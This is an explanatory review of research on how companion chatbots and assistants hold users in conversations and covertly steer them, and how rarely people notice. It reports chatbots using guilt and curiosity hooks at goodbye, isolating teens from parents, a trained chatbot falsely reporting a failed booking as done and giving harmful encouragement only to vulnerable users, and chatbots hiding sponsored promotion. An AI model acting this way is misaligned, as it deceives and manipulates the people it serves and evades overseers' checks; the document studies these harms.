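Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The curiosity hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked best. People could find out what the chatbot wanted to say only by writing back. The paper describes the effect as a 14-fold increase in messages, a multiple that is so large partly because people who received an ordinary farewell wrote almost nothing. The hook added about three short messages and 80 seconds.

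Eighty seconds is a small loss on one evening, but if the hook worked every night, a user would lose about eight hours over a year, and more if it drew them into a new conversation. Each person in the experiment said goodbye only once, so it can't show whether the hook would keep working or people would learn to ignore it.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with an ordinary farewell after either five or 15 minutes of chatting. The hook worked equally well after both. It seems to work even when users have little or no bond with the chatbot, but the experiment couldn't show how it affects people who have had a companion for months. Guilt, for example, might have more influence in a long relationship.

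### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After chatting with Jessie, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty her last reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy chatting more. In the researchers' statistical model, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some wrote a quick objection and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

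The second experiment shows more clearly that the hook made people want to continue without making them expect to enjoy it more, a small example of the gap between wanting and liking. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after the hook and 51 after an ordinary farewell, while expected enjoyment was about 57 after both. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the experiment is good evidence that the hook raised curiosity. The evidence that curiosity then kept people chatting is weaker, since it rests on correlations between people's ratings and their behaviour.

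Many people stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, and some responded in more than one way. When Jessie asked one participant "Don't I matter to you at all?", the participant replied "You have been more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. People still follow the rules of conversation when they know they are talking to software, as they did in early experiments on politeness to computers.

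Three-quarters of the people in these conversations repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement only by the number of messages would count their apologies and complaints as a success.

### A tactic that goes unpunished

Trying to stop users from ending a chat could annoy them enough that they quit the app. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 US adults a short exchange from a fictional companion app. A user said they were heading off, and the companion either replied neutrally or used one of the same five tactics. Participants rated how manipulative the reply was and said whether it would make them want to quit the app and whether they would warn others about it.

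Readers rated every tactic, including the curiosity hook, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. They did not want to punish every tactic, however.

| Companion's reply | Wish to quit (out of 100) | Wish to warn others (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity hook | 43 | 36 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 |
| Pressing for an answer | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving hurts the companion | 70 | 62 |
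| Restraint | 74 | 67 |

The curiosity hook did not significantly raise readers' wish to quit or warn others, or their belief that the company was legally liable or deserved to be sued. The "leaving too soon" reply raised only perceived liability, from 58 to 66.

In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas said that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by the hook. This experiment does not support that claim, because it shows that the tactic goes unpunished, not that people fail to notice it. It also doesn't show that people notice the hook during their own conversations, because the participants read somebody else's chat and the researchers asked them directly about manipulation.

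The tactic that held people longest was also among those that put them off least, which gives companies an incentive to use it. A company that tested all five might keep this tactic even if it dropped the arm-grabbing. Users may become less forgiving once they know about such tactics. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) quotes a participant who said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had "started to push me away from those platforms".

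### Other ways of holding on

Some companions act clingy throughout a relationship. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with a companion. Most also shared chat excerpts. Participants described companions that begged for love, claimed to need care and made unwanted sexual advances. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

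In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), Hiniker, Chen and colleagues sort this kind of behaviour into seven patterns: starting arguments, isolating users from other people, creating false intimacy, endlessly inviting another reply, asking for care, praising too much and making users doubt their own judgement. The researchers drew on interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and their own test conversations with Character.AI characters.

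Some patterns of interaction can lead users to spend more money or time on an app. One user said that arguments quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". Another disliked a companion's pleas not to be abandoned, but felt bad about pressing the button to replace them with a different reply. When a user worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew, a romantic companion answered that "just a few more minutes won't hurt".

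The examples of isolation are the most relevant to the displacement of human relationships. One chatbot said that parents "always get in the way and ruin the fun" and suggested running away. Another encouraged a user to cut off contact with someone and drafted the message. That advice could be sensible if the other person were abusive, and a short excerpt may leave out the reason. The researchers also picked the examples to illustrate their categories, so the examples show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

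General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude invite users to continue more gently than companion chatbots do. They often praise a question, answer it and then ask whether the user wants something more, such as other ways to cook potatoes. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* compared these closing questions to social media techniques. An offer of more help can be useful, though, and someone who wants only one potato recipe can ignore it more easily than a companion chatbot's plea to stay.

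Other parts of an app can also keep users from leaving. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded themselves using Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription. They marked every dark pattern they found, meaning a design feature that steers users into acting against their own intentions. All five apps had dark patterns, and the team counted 87 cases in which an app gave misleading information or hid or delayed something users needed to know.

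HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert whenever someone opens a chat, and suggests similar characters whenever they close one. Linky sets daily tasks, offers slot-machine games and sends unprompted messages from what appear to be other people. The audit counted such features but didn't measure their effect on users, so it can't show which ones keep people in an app.

Researchers have also begun to build tests of whether chatbots let users leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026) includes conversations in which a user wants to go. In one that it classes as safe, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides the receipt the user asked for and does not try to stop them from leaving.

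### How training can teach a chatbot to cling

Training can produce clingy replies without anyone asking for them, whereas somebody must have decided to add HiWaifu's pop-up. Companies often improve a chatbot by having people compare pairs of replies. They use these comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its replies higher scores.

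Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that people prefer A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a predicted 50% chance of choosing either one. If one leads by two points, the predicted chance of the annotator choosing it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

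Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, including whether they would write again within ten minutes or give a reply a thumbs-up. Its engineers generated several possible replies to users' messages, ranked them partly by these predictions and used the highest-ranked ones to train the next version of the chatbot.

Suppose a user types "goodnight". The chatbot could wish them a good sleep or say it has a secret to tell them. The experiment with Jessie suggests that the second reply would get far more answers, so a system that rewards further messages would tend to select it. After enough rounds of selection, the chatbot would hint at secrets at bedtime even though nobody had told it to.

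This is a plausible explanation for the manipulative goodbyes, but no one has traced a particular app's replies to its training. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the goodbyes come from training, developers' instructions or something else.

In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest rises were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The paper lists measures of engagement, style, safety and obedience to instructions, but none of loneliness or dependence.

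The engineers also found that a thumbs-up can be a misleading signal. Users tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. Partly for this reason, Meta used the model's predictions only to help choose training examples and did not reward the chatbot for them directly. When a user says goodbye, approval and continued chatting may even conflict as signals, since a warm farewell could get a thumbs-up while a curiosity hook gets another message.

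Chai's developers had used a similar idea earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how they trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the company kept over 30% more of its users. Yet Chai later had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five companion apps that used them. Its methods may have changed by then, but this suggests that training for engagement doesn't always produce a clingy chatbot.

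### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot to win users' approval. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it to earn better ratings.

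In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, it began supporting these plans. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book tickets but the booking system failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and rated good news more highly.

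The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The background descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to these vulnerable users and behave well with everyone else. It could do this even when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

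A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss such a problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect it, because the chatbot's scores hardly changed.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

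The researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not whether it has done so in any companion app. They also concern harmful advice and deception rather than attempts to keep users from leaving. But users who depend on a chatbot are the kind of minority studied in the experiment, and they probably supply a large share of an app's feedback because they use it so much.

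### How strongly people reward flattery

With real people, much depends on whether, and how strongly, they prefer flattering replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why even a modest preference could matter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training described above, if the reward model scores agreement above correction, training the chatbot harder to score well makes it agree more often.

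The simplest case is a system that writes several drafts of a reply and sends the one a reward model scores highest. Suppose one in five drafts flatters the user, and the reward model scores flattering drafts slightly but consistently higher. If the system writes eight drafts each time, at least one will be flattering in 83% of cases (1 − 0.8⁸), so 83% of its replies will be flattering, compared with 20% of its drafts.

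*From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on these data can make chatbots more likely to agree in some situations, but it does not teach them to flatter everyone.

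*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, points out that people usually make such judgements about a reply within a single session. They can say which reply feels more supportive now, but not which would leave them better off in a month. A man who chats until three in the morning may approve of every reply but regret the night as a whole.

### What the lawsuits allege

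Several court disputes now involve the question of whether a company meant its chatbot to discourage users from leaving, or knew that it did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe separate suits that eight US states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June.

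The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The research on training suggests that a chatbot can acquire such habits without anyone intending it, but that would not rebut a claim that the company learned of them and let them continue.

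Private plaintiffs filed five more suits against OpenAI in the same week. One is a proposed class action about children's data, and the other four concern people whom ChatGPT allegedly harmed. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three of the four, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It had already helped file a dozen suits in California. The state's courts have combined many of them into a single proceeding, and the organisation expects the new suits to join it.

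Some families allege that a chatbot weakened their relationship with their child. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from the people who could have helped. Families have made similar claims against Character.AI. In January 2026, that company and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, leaving the allegations undecided.

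CBS News's *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another lawsuit, in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" on a laptop from her school. That case has moved to a federal court in California.

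The chats that Hiniker and colleagues collected show that chatbots sometimes turn users against their parents, which makes the claims about families more plausible. The chats can't show what happened in any of these cases, or whether a chatbot caused a death. Courts can order companies to hand over full chat histories and internal test results, which outside researchers rarely see. Those records could show whether a company knew its chatbot was discouraging people from leaving or from turning to their families.

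## How often people notice that a chatbot is steering them

A companion chatbot that begs its user not to log off is applying pressure openly, but advice can serve a company's interests without looking like pressure. Researchers test how often people notice such steering by giving a chatbot a hidden aim, letting people talk to it, and asking them afterwards what they thought of it. Usually only a minority report that anything was wrong. None of these experiments used a companion that people had already bonded with.

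### What noticing requires

To fully notice steering, a user has to suspect a motive, spot the tactic and identify what the chatbot is pushing. Suppose a man tells his companion about a bad day, and it says it wishes he could hear its voice, which is a paid feature. He suspects a motive if he wonders whether the company gains from the remark. He spots the tactic if he realises the app makes its offer when he is feeling low. He identifies what it is pushing if he sees that the wish is an advert for a voice subscription.

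People can sense that a chatbot is steering them without knowing how. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 12 people talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim while labels under its messages named the tactics it was using. One participant had felt that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The chatbot was often so blunt that people recognised its intent without help, so the researchers made it subtler for their main experiment. How often people notice steering in a study therefore depends partly on how obvious the researchers make it.

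The usual framework for studying whether people notice steering is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about influence tactics, which they learn over years of dealing with adverts, salespeople and relatives. When people recognise a tactic, they interpret the message differently. For example, a customer who sees a shop assistant's compliment about a coat as part of the sale, rather than a friendly remark, can discount it, argue with it or still buy the coat.

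An experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports the model. Participants who learned that a chatbot's purpose was to persuade them scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them. They also argued back more, and the chatbot changed their views less. Greater awareness may explain this resistance, but these participants also found the chatbot colder, which alone could have made them resist.

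In Friestad and Wright's model, people also draw on what they know about the persuader. Most users know little about the instructions a company has given its chatbot, while the chatbot may have a lot of information about them. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) presents a newer framework that also includes the information a chatbot has about itself, the user and the situation. Researchers have not yet tested this framework in experiments.

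### Why a conversation hides the usual cues

Much of what people know about advertising is where adverts appear and what they look like. They expect them in the break between programmes, in a box beside an article or under a "Sponsored" label. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that in a chat, the model that answers a question also chooses which products to mention and how to describe them. A woman who asks a chatbot about running shoes for flat feet may get a paid recommendation, with reasons why the shoe suits her feet, in the same helpful tone as the rest of the answer and without a separate box that she could skip.

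Before chatbots, publishers and advertisers were already designing adverts to look like genuine articles. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), a paper about chatbots that look up documents before answering, describes these "native" adverts. A chatbot can go further by blending the advert into an answer it has written for one person.

Two experiments from 2024 suggested that people would find adverts in a chatbot's replies hard to spot. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, unlabelled personalised adverts or labelled ones. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and rated the replies with unlabelled adverts higher. Once they learned about the adverts, they called them manipulative and intrusive. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without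 Detection* (2024) tested a shopping assistant running on GPT-4 that asked people about their preferences and subtly steered them towards a particular product. The steering significantly changed what they chose.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi and colleagues ran a larger and more realistic test in January and February 2026. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software showed them books and randomly marked a fifth of these as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

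The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the results. In another, a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one of these, they also warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, and in another they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

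Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
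| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The researchers tested chatbots running on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them.

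The chatbots praised the sponsored books and undersold the others. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one. The two tactics most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the alternatives and describing them flatly. Both are hard to spot because a reader would have to notice a lack of enthusiasm about a book she knew nothing about. The link may not be causal, since the chatbots' tactics depended on what each person said.

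*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who made decisions about public policy, money or health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so watching for well-known tricks may protect people less than they expect.

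### What the detection score measures

The figure of 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot is easy to misread as the share of people who noticed. It is an average of individual scores. Each person's score is the proportion of the books they named that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. The average is roughly the share of people who reported bias multiplied by how accurate those people were:

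0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

Most people who failed to detect the steering didn't suspect any. About 78% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported no bias. The other 22% were usually right about which books it was promoting. Even when the chatbot was hiding its intent, 68% of the books that suspicious people named were sponsored. This score doesn't measure whether people could explain the tactic, and it doesn't penalise them for missing some of the sponsored books.

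About 11% of people reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that figure by only about 12 percentage points. When the chatbot also hid its intent, the rise was 4 points, which could be due to chance.

The survey question may also have missed some people who knew about the promotion. In the version with labels, the researchers had told participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, yet 60% said they perceived no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. But some may also have known that a book was sponsored and still thought the advice was fair. Similarly, some people in the unlabelled versions may have reported no bias because they noticed the promotion but didn't mind it.

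Participants may also have been more alert than usual because they had all agreed beforehand to take part in studies that might involve deception, which few ordinary shoppers expect. But the book they were choosing was free, and people may look harder for bias when they are spending their savings.

Hiding the chatbot's intent made its steering harder to notice but also less persuasive, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. To stay unnoticed, the chatbot used effective tactics less, tailoring its pitch to the reader less often and describing the other books more fully. In the researchers' statistical model, differences in tactics accounted for a little over half of the fall.

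Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly persuasive one led 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book and made 12 more suspicious. For the covert one, the increases were 14 and 4. In each case, about three extra people chose a sponsored book for every extra person who became suspicious, though the estimate for the covert chatbot is rough. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion would have to give up some influence, but it would keep a good deal of it.

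Some people did object once they learned which books were sponsored. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take a dollar instead, and could change this decision after the researchers explained the sponsorship. Among the 404 people who had used the persuasive chatbot, about 152 first kept their book. After the explanation, 26 of them took the dollar, while 5 people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. Most people stood by their choice, perhaps because a randomly promoted book can still be a good read. They might react differently to advice that had harmed them.

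### Harmful advice that people found helpful

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots that steered people towards options designed to be bad for them. The 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations. Some were about money, such as buying a fitness tracker, and the others were emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might need an expensive subscription, and a harmful response to criticism might be to blame oneself for everything.

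Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. A neutral one had instructions to help the user. A manipulative one had the hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and was told it would earn points for doing so. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

In emotional situations, people shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative chatbot, 41.5% with the one that had the list of tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one. Harmful shifts were more common in decisions about money, but the paper gives two sets of figures. Its text gives rates of 61.4% with the manipulative chatbot and 28.3% with the neutral one, while its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. The reported effect size, 0.68, matches the figures in the text. In both sets, the hidden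 aim raised harmful shifts by at least 26 percentage points.

Most people still called the manipulative chatbots helpful, and few mentioned signs that they were trying to influence them.

| Chatbot | Money: called it helpful | Money: mentioned influence | Emotional: called it helpful | Emotional: mentioned influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 0% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 13.2% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
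| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

These figures probably understate how many people noticed. The researchers asked participants for overall impressions and looked for mentions of an ulterior motive in the answers, but never asked directly about the chatbot's motives. A participant who suspected an ulterior motive but wrote only that the replies were too long would count as not having noticed.

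If people call a chatbot helpful, that is also weak evidence that they were fooled. People can find an adviser useful while knowing that it is biased, as customers do with a knowledgeable salesperson. Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but their questions can't distinguish participants who were unaware from those who didn't mind.

People mentioned influence less often in emotional situations than in those about money. This makes sense if people notice influence by first suspecting a motive. Somebody clearly profits from selling a fitness tracker, but it is less obvious who would gain from telling a person to avoid a friend after a quarrel. If the difference is real, it is worrying in the case of companion chatbots, because their conversations are more like the emotional situations.

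The evidence for this difference is thin, however. Each group had only about 40 people, so roughly 16 mentioned influence in the situations about money and 7 in the emotional ones. In the emotional situations, the manipulative chatbots did not differ significantly from the neutral one on this measure. The participants were also imagining somebody else's quarrel. People in a real quarrel might be more suspicious of bad advice, or more grateful for any advice.

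### Noticing more when asked to look

People are much better at noticing a chatbot's steering when a researcher asks them to judge a conversation than when they are having one. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 and showed them 11 pairs of chatbot replies. Only one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. The researchers did not tell participants this, but they asked whether anything in each pair felt manipulative or deceptive.

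Thirty-one of the 34 participants (91%) objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with unrequested adverts for lamps. The same number objected to a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old. But only 19 (56%) noticed when a chatbot padded its answer to prolong the conversation, and 17 (50%) noticed excessive flattery. How well participants thought they understood AI was not clearly linked to how much manipulation they recognised.

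The 91% for adverts is about four times the share of people who reported bias when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot promoted books. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a list of lamps with prices is a much cruder advert than a warm description of a novel. The interviews also made noticing easier, because participants had a neutral reply for comparison and a question that hinted at what to look for. Similarly, when De Freitas and colleagues asked people to rate clingy goodbyes in somebody else's chat, the readers recognised them as manipulative.

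The interviews help explain why people miss manipulation. Some participants saw flattery and agreement as normal politeness for a chatbot. One called a reply "heart-warming" although it congratulated a user for stopping their medication, then felt deceived after seeing a more responsible answer. Others focused on whether the chatbot had answered the question and paid little attention to how it answered. A few trusted the chatbot more than their own unease. One said a personal question had made them uncomfortable but did not call it manipulative.

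All of this could make steering by companion chatbots harder to notice. Their users expect warmth, so flattery is unlikely to stand out. In the interviews, people were quickest to object when a reply was biased, overstepped a boundary or interfered with a task. A user who wants a pleasant chat may have no task that flattery could interfere with.

When participants identified a manipulative reply, they still preferred it to the neutral one in 57 of 310 cases (18%). One person described a chatbot's flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way".

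### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

Steering that people don't notice may also have little effect on them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant with web search and voice chat, and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. A comparison group used the normal assistant, and a third group did the same but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

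Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change that could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the message. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The covert messages were also shorter. When basic income came up, the median conversation included 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open one.

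Users seem to have noticed something. Compared with people who had the normal assistant, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. If about one person in eight rated it one point higher, the average would rise by about 0.13. They trusted the chatbot as much as the comparison group trusted theirs, but were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

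Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasion that is both effective and unnoticed may be hard to achieve just by changing a chatbot's instructions. But the ratings are weak evidence of noticing, because they show a small change in suspicion across the group, not how many people could have identified basic income as the subject. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice even less.

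People can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. They rated the open conversation as far more intended to persuade, and more biased, than a chat about autumn, yet it changed many of their minds. Some may have found the arguments good, which would make this persuasion rather than manipulation.

The book and political experiments gave such different results partly because of who raised the subject. People choosing a book had asked for a recommendation, so the chatbot could steer every conversation, and few people had strong feelings about the alternatives. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test, paying people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 in the eight-week experiment on basic income.

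A companion's influence may therefore depend on what it is steering the user towards. It might have to wait weeks for a natural opportunity to influence the user's vote, but it would have one almost every evening to encourage the user to stay a little longer, confide in it first or pay for a new feature.

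## Whether attachment makes manipulation harder to notice

In most experiments on steering, people had met the chatbot only minutes before it tried to influence them. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year may trust it far more and question it less. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that people who trust and emotionally depend on chatbots may struggle to tell when to doubt a reply. They support this hypothesis with surveys and reports of mental-health crises, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

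The argument is that attachment raises trust, and people who trust a chatbot check it less, which makes manipulation easier to miss. For example, a woman who is fond of her companion may assume that it means well and subscribe to the paid plan without noticing that it mentions the plan whenever she sounds low.

Even if every link holds, the overall effect could be small. If attachment works only through this chain and each link has a standardised coefficient of 0.3, the effect of the whole chain is:

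0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

A person one standard deviation more attached than average would then miss only about 0.03 standard deviations more manipulation. So even good evidence for one link is only weak evidence that attachment makes manipulation harder to notice. Attachment could also have a more direct effect if users don't want to think badly of a companion they love, but studies of trust can't test that.

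### From attachment to trust

In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more. Either could lead to the other. Someone might trust a chatbot because they are fond of it, or grow fond of it because it has given good advice.

In Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial, warm chatbots increased people's attachment and slightly increased their reliance on the chatbot. But the warm chatbots also flattered people more, and flattery can raise trust by itself, so the trial doesn't show that attachment caused the extra reliance. It is plausible that attachment makes manipulation harder to notice, but the idea has only some indirect experimental support.

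### From trust to less checking

*Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's answers without checking them independently. Trust in this sense makes manipulation harder to notice almost by definition, but evidence is needed to show whether feeling close to a chatbot produces this kind of trust.

One review gives some reasons to think attachment makes manipulation harder to notice. People tend to overestimate a chatbot's accuracy when it sounds fluent and confident, and feeling understood can deepen their trust even when they can't verify what it tells them. In emotional moments, even careful users may choose reassurance over checking. People are more likely to consult another source when the stakes are high, as with medical or legal questions. But someone who asks a companion whether to leave their husband can't look up the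 answer, even though the stakes are high.

People often fail to check what an AI system tells them, even when they have no bond with it. Jaidka and Cai describe a study that tracked 900 US adults online. When a search page showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in only 1% of visits. In an experiment in the United States and India, people who explored political information through a chatbot felt more confident than people who saw a list of results. Those who used one version of the chatbot also became worse at recognising misinformation.

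However, people who use AI heavily do not necessarily trust it. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two-thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In another survey, people who valued AI for emotional support were about three times as likely as others to worry about emotional dependency. Someone can therefore rely on a chatbot and still be wary of it, although worrying about one's own dependence is different from distrusting the chatbot's advice.

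### Flattery that people take for honesty

According to Dohnány and colleagues, users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people considered a personal conflict and received a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

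| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, after flattery | Willingness to make amends, after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When people wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The researchers did not include a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic.

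People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and often missed the flattery. In a preprint of the same name, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" for the flattering chatbot about as often as for the critical one. Yet in the live chats, the researchers had told the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified.

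These people had each had only one conversation with the chatbot, so they did not need a bond with it to mistake flattery for an honest opinion. The experiments can't show whether a bond would have made the mistake more common.

In the second experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the source less and thought its advice was worse, but its flattery swayed them just as much. This is evidence against the idea that trust is what leaves people open to influence.

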